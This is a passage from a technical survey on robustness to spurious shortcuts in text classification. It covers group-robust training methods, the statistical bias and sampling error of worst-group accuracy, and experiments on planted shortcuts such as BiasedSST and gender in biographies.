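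Without a further constraint, the assigner could divide the data uselessly, for example by putting all negative reviews in one group. Wu and colleagues therefore penalize any difference between the label proportions in each estimated group and those in the full data. The correct division of the film reviews incurs no penalty, because the majority group has 475 negative and 475 positive reviews and the minority group has 25 of each.

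Q-Diversity also creates new training examples, whereas reweighting only trains the classifier more often on the same few minority texts. Wu and colleagues form weighted averages of two examples and of their labels, with at least one of the two taken from the estimated minority. When the other comes from the majority, it gets the smaller weight so that the new example does not contain too much of the shortcut.

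### Group labels in model selection

Methods that train without group labels often still need them to choose hyperparameters. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and all three did much worse when tuned for average accuracy instead. JTT's hyperparameters include $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, which determine which examples get more weight and how much. The validation sets were 2 to 10 times smaller than the training sets, so labelling them takes less work, but someone still has to know the shortcut to define the groups.

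Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this literature tune on data with group labels. They argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them. On this view, DFR and JTT can use the same labels and differ only in that DFR trains on them, while JTT uses them just to choose between models.

P-DRO has its own rule for selecting a classifier, called Minmax. Michel and colleagues save copies of the classifier and the adversary at regular intervals during training. They exclude adversaries that have moved too far from the training distribution, compute each classifier's validation loss under the weights of each remaining adversary, and keep the classifier whose highest loss is lowest. RP-DRO uses the same idea but counts errors instead of averaging the loss. Neither rule needs group labels. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*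 provides group labels only to Group DRO in its comparison, and not to CVaR DRO or KL DRO. "CVaR DRO" can therefore mean a method with or without group labels, depending on the experiment. Wu and colleagues use no group labels for Q-Diversity, in training or in validation.

PoE and IRM do not prescribe a selection rule, so the information they use also depends on the experiment.

| Method | Information needed in training | Group labels for model selection | What is trained |
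|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary labels only | Depends on the experiment | Whole classifier |
| Group DRO | Group label for every example | Yes | Whole classifier, with changing group weights |
| Reweighting, subsampling | Group label for every example | Yes | Whole classifier |
| DFR | Group labels on a small held-out set | Yes, the same set | Whole classifier without group labels, then a new last layer |
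| PoE | A bias model for a named shortcut | Depends on the experiment | Bias model, then the main classifier |
| IRM (IRMv1) | Environments in which the shortcut varies in strength | Depends on the experiment | Whole classifier, or only the last layer |
| JTT | Ordinary labels only | Yes | Whole classifier, twice |
| Learning from Failure | Ordinary labels only | Yes in the tests by Liu and colleagues | Two classifiers side by side |
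| CVaR DRO | Ordinary labels only | Yes for Liu and colleagues, no for Michel and colleagues | Whole classifier |
| KL DRO | Ordinary labels only | No in the tests by Michel and colleagues | Whole classifier |
| P-DRO | Ordinary labels only | No | Classifier and a language model |
| RP-DRO | Ordinary labels only | No | Classifier and a second network that sets weights |
| Q-Diversity | Ordinary labels only | No | Classifier and a group assigner |

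## What theory and statistics say about worst-group accuracy

### A floor for every mixture of the groups

Worst-group accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy for every test set that mixes the same groups in different proportions. Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy $A_g$ by its share $q_g$ of the test texts. The shares are never negative and sum to 1, so

$$\sum_g q_g A_g \;\ge\; \sum_g q_g \min_h A_h \;=\; \min_h A_h .$$

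Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set, so it can't be lower than worst-group accuracy. The two are equal when the test set contains only the worst group.

Average accuracy guarantees little about worst-group accuracy. If a classifier gets a share $e$ of all texts wrong, those errors may all fall in one group. If that group makes up a share $p$ of the texts, its accuracy can be as low as $1 - e/p$, or zero if $p$ is smaller than $e$. In the training data of Sagawa and colleagues, the smallest MultiNLI group (entailment with a negation word in the hypothesis) has 1,521 of 206,175 examples, or 0.74%. A classifier with an average accuracy of 82.5% could get every example in such a group wrong.

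The lower limit holds only if each $A_g$ stays the same when the test set changes, as it does under a pure subpopulation shift. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) points out that methods based on predefined groups give no guarantee for other shifts, such as a new group appearing.

This limit can fail in the film review example. The content classifier is right on 80% of the reviews in each group. Suppose this average combines 85% accuracy on plainly worded reviews, which make up 90% of every group, with 35% accuracy on sarcastic reviews, which make up the other 10%. On a new platform where 60% of reviews are sarcastic, accuracy is $0.4 \times 85 + 0.6 \times 35 = 55\%$. This is 25 points below the worst-group accuracy on the original test set, although the label and the marker still define the same four groups.

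A weaker bound holds if we can limit how much each group changes. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of labelled texts within a group (the total variation distance). The texts that the classifier gets right are one such set, so a group's accuracy can fall by at most $d$, and overall accuracy is at least $\min_g A_g - d$. For text from new writers or products, few exact texts recur, so $d$ may be close to 1, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Worst-group accuracy therefore does not bound accuracy under domain shift. Only experiments can establish whether the two still rise and fall together.

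Group DRO can tolerate some error in how the groups are defined. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs in which gender was a shortcut for predicting hair colour. They replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick is a close substitute for gender in these photographs, so the result does not extend to shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

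### Why Group DRO can match ordinary training

If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the training data, the average loss is $L = \sum_g p_g L_g$. No loss is negative, so $p_g L_g$ cannot exceed $L$, and

$$L_g \le \frac{L}{p_g} \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

The loss of the smallest MultiNLI group is therefore at most 136 times the average. A large network can fit every training example and bring the average loss close to zero, which brings the loss of every group close to zero. The network is then close to optimal for ordinary training, for Group DRO and for any fixed set of positive weights. Group DRO's updates also shrink, because the factor $\exp(\eta \ell)$ that raises a group's weight is close to 1 for all groups and the gradients that the weights multiply are close to 0.

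The remaining part is the generalization gap, the difference between a group's loss on new examples and its loss on the training examples. Group DRO does not act on this gap directly. The convergence theorem of Sagawa and colleagues also covers only training loss. It shows that, for convex losses, the distance from the best possible worst-group training loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, but a low worst-group loss on the training data need not lead to a low one on new data.

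To test the argument, they fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared the results with those after 3 epochs. Stopping early is a form of regularization, a term for any measure that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

| Epochs | Method | Average, training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
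| 20 | Ordinary training | 99.9% | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| 20 | Group DRO | 99.3% | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| 3 | Ordinary training | 91.5% | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| 3 | Group DRO | 86.1% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

After 20 epochs, Group DRO and ordinary training differ by only 0.7 points in worst-group accuracy. Stopping after 3 epochs raises Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points and lowers its average accuracy by 0.6 points, but it barely helps ordinary training. That early, neither network fits all the examples, so the objective determines which ones it fits. Ordinary training sacrifices accuracy on the worst group, while Group DRO keeps accuracy more even across groups. Early stopping also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group, from about 33 points to 6 for Group DRO.

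Another form of regularization, the $\ell_2$ penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than it was without a penalty. On the celebrity photographs, a strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7% with Group DRO but lowered it slightly, from 41.1% to 37.8%, with ordinary training. The theory explains why some regularization is necessary, but it does not predict which form will work on which dataset.

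The argument is also consistent with Group DRO outperforming ordinary training without extra regularization, because many different networks reach zero training loss and the two procedures may arrive at different ones. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, both methods fitted all the training examples, but worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with Group DRO and 60.0% with ordinary training.

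Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with reweighting, which they implemented by sampling every group equally often. This time they searched over more settings and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with reweighting and 77.7% with Group DRO. They suggest that reweighting emphasized the rare group too much at the expense of the others. But we should first check whether the 1.6-point difference between reweighting and ordinary training is larger than the measurement error.

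### Sampling error in a small group

A test set is a sample, and the worst group is often a small part of it. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is $A$ and the test set contains $n$ independent examples from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} .$$

MultiNLI's standard split puts about 90% of the data in the training set, which leaves few test examples in the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the training and development data and re-split them into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test data. They report standard errors of 1.6 points for both ordinary training and reweighting, and 1.4 for Group DRO, which correspond to a group of about 900 test examples.

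If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.4^2} = 2.1$ points between Group DRO and ordinary training, and 2.3 points between reweighting and ordinary training. Group DRO's lead of 11.3 points over ordinary training is more than five times its standard error. Ordinary training's lead of 1.6 points over reweighting is less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence that reweighting does harm.

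Researchers who keep the standard split have far fewer examples to work with. In the UNMASK experiments of Ravuru and Srivastava, the hardest MultiNLI group, neutral pairs with a negation word, has 87 test examples. One example is then worth 1.15 points. Three methods applied to RoBERTa tie at exactly 77.01%, because each is right on 67 of the 87 examples on average. At that accuracy, the standard error for a single trained model is

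$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{87}} = 0.045,$$

or 4.5 points. An approximate 95% interval runs from 68% to 86%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,800 examples from this one group.

Two methods are usually tested on the same examples, so a comparison should focus on the examples where they disagree, since only those affect the difference in accuracy. Ordinary training of RoBERTa got 71.26% on the same group, or 62 of 87 examples, and the three tied methods each got five more right. Suppose that one of them disagrees with ordinary training on 15 examples and is right on 10 of those. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. A gain of 5.75 points on this group is therefore not enough to show that a method works.

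Many papers report a mean and a standard deviation over three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The standard deviations for the three tied methods are 1.99, 4.14 and 4.60 points. They measure how much the score changes when the classifier is retrained, but all three runs are tested on the same 87 texts. If those texts are unusually easy, they raise the scores from all three runs, and the standard deviation does not reflect this.

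If three runs made identical predictions, their standard deviation would be zero, but the standard error of their mean would still be 4.5 points. If every text had the same 77% chance of a correct answer, independently in each run, averaging three runs would reduce the standard error to $4.5/\sqrt{3} = 2.6$ points. Real runs fall between these extremes because some texts are hard for every run. Training with more seeds makes the average more precise, but reducing the error that the runs share requires more test texts.

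### The minimum is too low on average

Measured worst-group accuracy also has a systematic error. Let $\hat A_g$ be the measured accuracy of group $g$. The minimum $\min_g \hat A_g$ is never larger than the measured accuracy of the group that is truly worst. Taking averages over many possible test sets gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat A_g\Big] \le \min_g A_g .$$

Each group's measured accuracy is right on average, but the lowest one tends to come from a group with an unlucky sample, so it underestimates worst-group accuracy on average. This bias is largest when all groups have the same true accuracy. If $K$ independent groups also have the same size, and their errors are roughly normal, the minimum is on average $c_K$ standard errors below the true accuracy, where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables. For six groups, $c_6 = 1.27$. The table gives the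 resulting bias when the true accuracy is 80% in every group.

| Number of groups | Bias in standard errors | Bias with 87 examples per group | Bias with 900 examples per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 6 | 1.27 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.6 points | 2.4 points |

With six groups of 87 examples each, a classifier that is 80% accurate on every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy of 74.6% on average. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) discuss the same effect for image classification in *Stylized Meta-Album*, with datasets of up to 400 groups. The expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows, even if all group accuracies come from one distribution. Worst-group accuracies on datasets with different numbers of groups are therefore not directly comparable. For choosing hyperparameters,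 they propose a measure based on the $M$ worst groups. With many groups, this led to better final worst-group accuracy than tuning on the single worst group.

The bias is small when one group is much worse than the rest, because that group almost always comes out lowest. It is larger when the groups are equally accurate, so a method that makes them equal can look worse than it is. Suppose ordinary training has a true accuracy of 66% in one group and 85% in five others, while a debiasing method brings all six to 78%. With 87 examples per group, the measured minimum averages close to 66% for ordinary training but about 72.4% for the debiasing method, so the true gain of 12 points appears as about 6.4.

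Model selection creates a bias in the other direction. Developers who try many settings and keep the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy favor settings that were lucky on the few minority examples in the validation set. The chosen setting's validation score is then likely to be too high, so they need a separate test set to measure its accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set with balanced backgrounds, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data.

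Other summaries of group accuracy have similar problems. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined measures of how much performance differs between groups, including the gap between the best and the worst. These measures exaggerate the differences, most of all when some groups are small. For the variance of the group accuracies, the size of the error has a simple form:

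$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g} \text{SE}_g^2 .$$

The six groups of 87 examples each have the same true accuracy, but each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.3 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracies is therefore $2 \times 1.27$ standard errors, or about 11 points.

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws new samples from the test set with replacement and recomputes the measure on each. Lum and colleagues show that this resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the test set, so simple bootstrap intervals often miss the true value. Their estimator subtracts both sources of noise from the variance between groups, but it does not correct worst-group accuracy itself. On a dataset of personal incomes, group differences that looked statistically significant with the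 uncorrected measures were no longer significant after the correction.

For the mixture guarantee, a developer needs a lower limit on the true worst-group accuracy, and can get one by computing a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for each group and taking the smallest. The result is at or below the true worst-group accuracy at least 95% of the time, because only the limit for the truly worst group has to be correct. For the group with 67 of 87 correct answers, the limit is $77.0 - 1.645 \times 4.5 = 69.6\%$. If this is the smallest limit, the data support a guarantee of about 70% for mixtures of these groups, rather than the observed 77%.

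### Worst-case subpopulations without named groups

Worst-group accuracy requires a list of groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) replaces the list with a minimum subpopulation size. The developer chooses this size, as a share $\alpha$ of the data, and a set of attributes $Z$, such as text length or the writer's age. The measure is the highest average loss in any subpopulation that is at least this large and differs from the rest of the data only in how common the values of $Z$ are.

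Let $\mu(Z)$ be the average loss among examples with attributes $Z$. The worst subpopulation is the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest $\mu(Z)$, so its loss is the CVaR from the previous section, applied to $\mu(Z)$ instead of individual losses. Attributes can be continuous, and the measure covers their combinations without a list of them. For example, in data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, a model's errors varied much more between combinations of age and race than between ages or races alone.

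The next table applies the measure to the 1,000 film reviews, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The attributes are first the label and the marker, then the full text and its label. Each entry is the accuracy in the worst subpopulation of the given size.

| Minimum share $\alpha$ | Marker-only, $Z$ = label and marker | Content, $Z$ = label and marker | Marker-only, $Z$ = text and label | Content, $Z$ = text and label |
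|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 95% | 80% |

With the label and the marker as attributes, the measure reveals the marker-only classifier's weakness when $\alpha$ is small. A developer who doesn't want to choose $\alpha$ can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest share of the population at which the classifier stays within it. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness. For a maximum error rate of 20%, the certificate is 25% for the marker-only classifier, while the content classifier stays within the limit in subpopulations of every size.

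Estimating the measure is difficult because a test set contains the loss on single examples but not $\mu(Z)$, the average for given attributes. Li and colleagues divide the test data into parts and repeat the following steps for each part:

1. On the other parts, fit a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts the loss from $Z$, and find the threshold $\hat q$ that a share $\alpha$ of its predictions exceed.
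2. On the part left out, average the highest predicted losses, up to a share of $\alpha$.
3. Correct this average using the difference between actual and predicted loss for the examples above the threshold.

With $m$ examples in the part left out, the estimate is

$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(\hat\mu(Z_i) - \eta,\, 0\big) \Big\} + \frac{1}{\alpha m} \sum_{i:\, \hat\mu(Z_i) \ge \hat q} \big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\big).$$

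The first term is the average from step 2, and the second is the correction. If the threshold selects exactly a share $\alpha$ of the left-out part, the predictions cancel and the estimate equals the average actual loss on the selected examples. Other data determined the selection, so the estimate avoids the unlucky-sample bias of the ordinary minimum. The final estimate is the average over all parts, and its confidence interval is valid for large samples if $\hat\mu$ is accurate enough.

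If $\hat\mu$ is too low where the model does badly, the selected examples are not the worst ones and the estimate can be too optimistic. Small subpopulations also remain hard to measure, because with 10,000 test texts and $\alpha = 5\%$, the estimate uses the actual losses of only about 500. Like the mixture bound, the guarantee holds only if the average loss for given attributes stays the same, so it doesn't cover a new source whose texts differ in other ways. Li and colleagues applied the measure to drug doses and land-use images, not to text classification.

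The last two columns of the film review table show how the measure can become too pessimistic. When $Z$ contains the full text and its label, a subpopulation can consist of exactly the examples that the classifier gets wrong. If the overall error rate is $e$, the accuracy in the worst subpopulation is $1 - e/\alpha$, or zero if $\alpha$ is smaller than $e$. At any given size, this depends only on average accuracy, so the marker-only classifier does at least as well as the content classifier. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* cites a related result that, when the loss counts errors, training against such unrestricted worst cases gives the same solution as ordinary training.

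Wrong labels make this worse. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier has a measured accuracy of 0% on the subpopulation of mislabeled texts. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* calls such sets contrived and proposes to consider only groups that a simple function can pick out among texts with the same label. Like RP-DRO, the method uses a second model to assign the weights, but it limits that model's capacity. This makes the worst case less pessimistic, but it may miss a real weakness on texts that are hard to describe simply, such as sarcastic ones.

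## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the text

In real data, researchers don't know exactly how a shortcut came to predict the label, or which other shortcuts are present. They can avoid this uncertainty by planting a word, sentence or name that is irrelevant to the task, mostly in texts with one label. In the test data, they break or reverse the link between the planted feature and the label. If two versions of a text differ only in the planted feature, that feature must cause any difference in the classifier's predictions.

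### One word at the start of a film review

Michel and colleagues built BiasedSST to test P-DRO. They started from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. In the training and validation data, they put "so ," before 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones. For example, "I hated this movie" became "so, I hated this movie". If the two labels are equally common, the groups have the same proportions as in the example of 1,000 film reviews. In the test data, half the sentences of each class have the marker, which leaves enough examples in every group. The average accuracy still weights the groups by their shares of the training data.

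The classifier is a one-layer BiLSTM, a small, older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions. The table gives means over five training runs, with standard deviations for worst-group accuracy. The figures for CVaR DRO, χ² DRO and RP-DRO come from the later paper by Michel and colleagues. χ² DRO limits the reweighting by a different distance than KL DRO.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
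|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.15% ± 0.97 | 95.09% |
| χ² DRO | 4.65% ± 1.61 | 95.10% |
| Topic DRO | 5.18% ± 1.46 | 95.00% |
| CVaR DRO | 24.42% ± 6.82 | 89.03% |
| KL DRO | 28.11% ± 2.16 | 92.45% |
| P-DRO | 34.98% ± 9.39 | 84.21% |
| P-DRO with a weaker language model | 43.68% ± 4.93 | 86.58% |
| RP-DRO | 50.70% ± 7.33 | 86.60% |
| Group DRO with the true groups (oracle) | 67.71% ± 3.03 | 77.91% |

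A classifier that used only the marker would score 0% in the worst group and 95% on average. Ordinary training scores close to this, so it learned little else. Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 66 points but lowers the average by 17. Every sentence in a group has the same label, so random guessing would be right half the time in each group. P-DRO is wrong on most sentences in its worst group, and RP-DRO does about as well as guessing in its worst group.

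Topic DRO applies the Group DRO update to topics that a separate model finds in the text. Michel and colleagues kept common words such as "so" in the topic model's input because removing them would have hidden the planted marker. Worst-group accuracy still rose by only 3 points. Automatically discovered groups help only if they correspond to the shortcut.

P-DRO's adversary is a language model, and the table includes a version with a much weaker one, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 227 instead of 50. That version's worst-group accuracy was 8.7 points higher, with a standard error of about 4.7 points from differences between runs, so P-DRO doesn't seem to need a good language model. RP-DRO leads the original P-DRO by 15.7 points, about three standard errors, but it leads the version with the weaker model by only 7.0 points, less than two standard errors.

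In the main text of the RP-DRO paper, Michel and colleagues say the marker goes with positive labels, but according to their appendix, positive sentences with the marker make up only 2.5% of the training data. The results for ordinary training are also identical in the two papers, so the marker must go with negative labels in both.

### The choice of stopping point

P-DRO's result depends heavily on which checkpoint the developer keeps. Michel and colleagues trained the classifier for 50 epochs and compared several rules for choosing a checkpoint using the validation data.

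| Rule for choosing the copy | Worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | 0.00% |
| Minmax without a limit on the adversaries | 25.22% |
| Minmax with the limit | 31.30% |
| Cheaper approximation of Minmax with the limit | 32.17% |
| Highest worst-group accuracy (oracle) | 50.95% |

Choosing a copy by average accuracy undoes the debiasing completely. The marker is as reliable in the validation data as in the training data, so the copy with the best average is one that relies on the marker. Minmax recovers about 60% of the oracle's accuracy without group labels. The oracle figure is somewhat too high because the same sentences are used to choose the copy and to score it. The sample is also very small. Several of these averages are consistent with a worst group of only 23 validation sentences (32.17% is 37 correct answers out of 115 over five runs), so a single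 sentence can change the accuracy of one run by more than 4 points.

The hyperparameters affect accuracy mainly by changing which checkpoint the stopping rule selects. When Michel and colleagues estimated the scale of the adversary's weights from 5 batches instead of 10, the accuracy of the checkpoint selected with Minmax stopping rose from 32.17% to 44.74%. With oracle stopping, accuracy was almost the same in the two settings, at 50.43% and 50.95%.

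The stopping point may also explain an inconsistency in the RP-DRO results. In a test of different batch sizes, Michel and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 32.97% and an average accuracy of 92.42% for ordinary training, but their main comparison lists 2.15% and 95.09%. They don't explain the difference. With the same batch size, RP-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 44.15% in that test, a gain of 11 points over ordinary training, compared with 49 points in the main comparison.

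### Q-Diversity on BiasedSST

Wu and colleagues report the best result on BiasedSST, where Q-Diversity reaches a worst-group accuracy of 68.2% and an average accuracy of 95.9%. This would match Group DRO on the worst group without using group labels or losing average accuracy. The average must weight the groups by their training proportions, as in the original experiments, because the average of four equally weighted groups could not exceed 92.1% if one of them were at 68.2%.

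The comparison with other methods is less reliable. The figures for ordinary training and Group DRO are those of the BiLSTM in the P-DRO experiments, but Wu and colleagues do not state which encoder Q-Diversity used here. If it was pretrained, part of the gain comes from the encoder. Their figures for "CVaR DRO" (28.1% and 92.5%) and "JTT" (35.0% and 84.2%) match the published figures for KL DRO and P-DRO, respectively, so the table cannot be used to compare Q-Diversity with JTT. They also treat accuracy on positive reviews without the marker as the measure of robustness, but this is one of the two large groups, in which a classifier that follows the marker gives the right answer.

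A smaller experiment on the same data supports creating new minority examples. As Wu and colleagues added more synthetic texts to the minority, the classifier's decision boundary moved further from the minority examples, and worst-group accuracy rose.

### Wrong labels

Researchers can also use planted data to test whether a method confuses minority examples with mislabelled ones. Michel and colleagues gave each BiasedSST training label a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one. A random label matches the original half the time, so about 5% of the labels became wrong. The marker also misleads in 5% of the sentences, so a method that selects high-loss examples now picks about as many mislabelled examples as useful ones.

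The average accuracy of KL, CVaR and χ² DRO fell from about 85% to 65%, while that of RP-DRO fell by about 5 points. When the probability of a random label reached 0.5, all the methods did no better than guessing. To keep the comparison simple, Michel and colleagues ran one setting per method and used the true groups to choose when to stop training.

They also checked which validation sentences the adversary weighted most heavily after one epoch. Positive sentences with the marker made up 26% of the tenth of the data with the highest RP-DRO weights, but only 9% of the tenth with the highest losses. Even if all of these sentences fell in one tenth, they would make up little more than a quarter of it, so RP-DRO's adversary had given high weights to nearly all of them. Many of the sentences with the highest losses were simply hard to judge, such as a negative one that calls a film "an absurdist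 comedy about alienation, separation and loss".

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test by flipping labels at random in MultiNLI. Q-Diversity kept a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training and Group DRO. JTT did poorly even with little noise, as one would expect from a method that relies on a first model's errors.

### Three ways a shortcut can arise

In BiasedSST, the label determines how likely the marker is to appear. Real shortcuts can also have other origins, and Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on three kinds. The label can cause the shortcut, as when crowd workers add a negation to write a contradiction. A hidden cause can affect both the label and the shortcut (confounding). Or the way the data was collected can make certain combinations of label and feature more common than they are elsewhere (selection).

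The experiments cover three tasks: classifying Amazon book reviews as helpful or unhelpful, AG News articles by four topics, and IMDB film descriptions as thrillers or romances. Each dataset has roughly 88,000 to 128,000 texts, with 80% used for training. Grunenwald and colleagues split the training texts into two environments, made the shortcut more useful in one than in the other, and reversed it in the test data.

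| Origin of the shortcut | Quantity that varies | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | Inserted word matches the label | 70% | 90% | 0% |
| Confounding | Inserted word misreports the hidden cause | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Selection | Text has the typical combination of label and feature | 70% | 90% | 0% |

For shortcuts caused by the label, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" before every function word, such as "the" or "of", which spreads the signal over the whole text. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong so that the labels would be harder to learn from the content. The inserted word matches the label in 80% of the pooled data, as the marker did in the earlier IRM example.

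The selection experiments created a shortcut by choosing which texts to keep, without inserting anything into them. The shortcut was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for the other two datasets. For instance, most romances in the training data had long descriptions, while all romances in the test data had short ones.

Both methods used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, as the frozen encoder. In the table, "same distribution" means validation data in which the shortcut works as it did in training. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of reversed texts above which IRM would be more accurate on a mixture of the two test sets.

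| Origin | Dataset | Reversed: ordinary training | Reversed: IRM | Same distribution: ordinary training | Same distribution: IRM | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | Amazon | 11.7% | 67.2% | 81.4% | 75.8% | 9% |
| Caused by the label | AG News | 41.7% | 79.8% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 10% |
| Caused by the label | IMDB | 14.7% | 72.8% | 81.2% | 79.0% | 4% |
| Confounding | Amazon | 50.1% | 63.8% | 86.9% | 83.3% | 21% |
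| Confounding | AG News | 24.4% | 69.9% | 86.2% | 74.5% | 20% |
| Confounding | IMDB | 62.2% | 69.1% | 74.0% | 71.8% | 24% |
| Selection | Amazon | 54.4% | 72.1% | 84.3% | 78.8% | 24% |
| Selection | AG News | 75.6% | 83.6% | 92.6% | 88.1% | 36% |
| Selection | IMDB | 20.9% | 70.1% | 79.4% | 71.6% | 14% |

IRM was ahead on all nine reversed test sets, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but behind on all nine ordinary ones, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. A developer who expects the shortcut to reverse in 15% of future texts would gain from IRM in four of the nine settings, those with a break-even share below 15%.

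The results for confounding need more caution than the others. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by accuracy on reversed data, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not have. The choice made little difference in most settings. But under confounding, the table from this search shows ordinary training beating every version of IRM in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise, although the accompanying text describes IRM as consistently better. On AG News with 20% noise, ordinary training and the best version of IRM score 81.4% and 78.3% in this table, but 24.4% and 69.9% in the main results. The search averaged over two shortcut strengths, but that does not explain such a reversal. For shortcuts caused by the label or by selection, the search mostly agrees with the main results.

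### How much the environments must differ

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested how much the shortcut's reliability must differ between environments for IRM to reject it. For label-generated and selected features, they kept the average reliability at 85% and varied the gap between the environments, so a gap of 20 points meant reliabilities of 75% and 95%. Even a small gap helped, and accuracy on reversed data tended to rise as the gap widened.

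The IRMv1 penalty explains this pattern. Consider a marker-only classifier that gives a probability of 85% to the label the marker indicates, in two environments separated by a gap $\Delta$. Its score is $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735$, and the derivative in the penalty is $1.735 \times \Delta/2$ in size in each environment. The total penalty is therefore

$$\lambda \times 2 \times \left(1.735 \times \frac{\Delta}{2}\right)^2 \approx 1.5\,\lambda\,\Delta^2 .$$

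The marker-only classifier's loss, summed over both environments, is 0.845. A content classifier that is right 80% of the time has a summed loss of 1.001 and no penalty. With $\lambda = 100$, the value in the main experiments, the marker-only classifier's penalty is $150\,\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between environments. It becomes the worse choice once this penalty exceeds 0.155, at a gap of about 3 points. A strong penalty therefore makes up for a small difference between environments if there is enough data to measure that difference.

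Label noise hurts ordinary training but helps IRM. It makes the content less reliable without weakening the shortcut. In the search for $\lambda$, which used reversed film descriptions with a label-generated shortcut, 25% label noise lowered the accuracy of ordinary training from 51.6% to 7.5% and raised that of IRM with $\lambda = 100$ from 68.5% to 73.8%. On AG News without noise, ordinary training reached 80.7% and IRM 73.3%, because the content was reliable enough that the shortcut did less harm than IRM's penalty. Part of IRM's advantage in the main experiments therefore depends on the added noise.

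### Gender in biographies and names of actors

Grunenwald and colleagues next used shortcuts that occur naturally and controlled only their frequency. They drew on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labeled with each person's profession and binary gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that the person had the typical gender for the profession in 99% of cases in one environment, 80% in the other and 0% in the test data. They again added label noise, this time 25%.

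Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on the reversed data was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. The gender shortcut lowered accuracy most when the two professions were similar. For the five most similar pairs, accuracy was 28.3% with ordinary training and 72.3% with IRM, compared with 58.4% and 85.3% for the five least similar. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below random guessing.

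With six professions from different fields, ordinary training did much better. In a single run, it scored 89.7% on data like the training data and 70.6% after the reversal, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue. The shortcut is therefore close to its most harmful in a test that pairs similar professions.

The other experiment was similar to the Spielberg example but used actors' names. In 5% of film reviews, the data generator replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. The name matched the label in 100% of the altered reviews in one environment and 85% in the other. Unlike "moon" or "so", these names may already have positive or negative associations from pretraining. Grunenwald and colleagues compared each original test review with versions containing the name that matched its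 label or the name that contradicted it.

| Method | Original review | Name agrees with label | Name contradicts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

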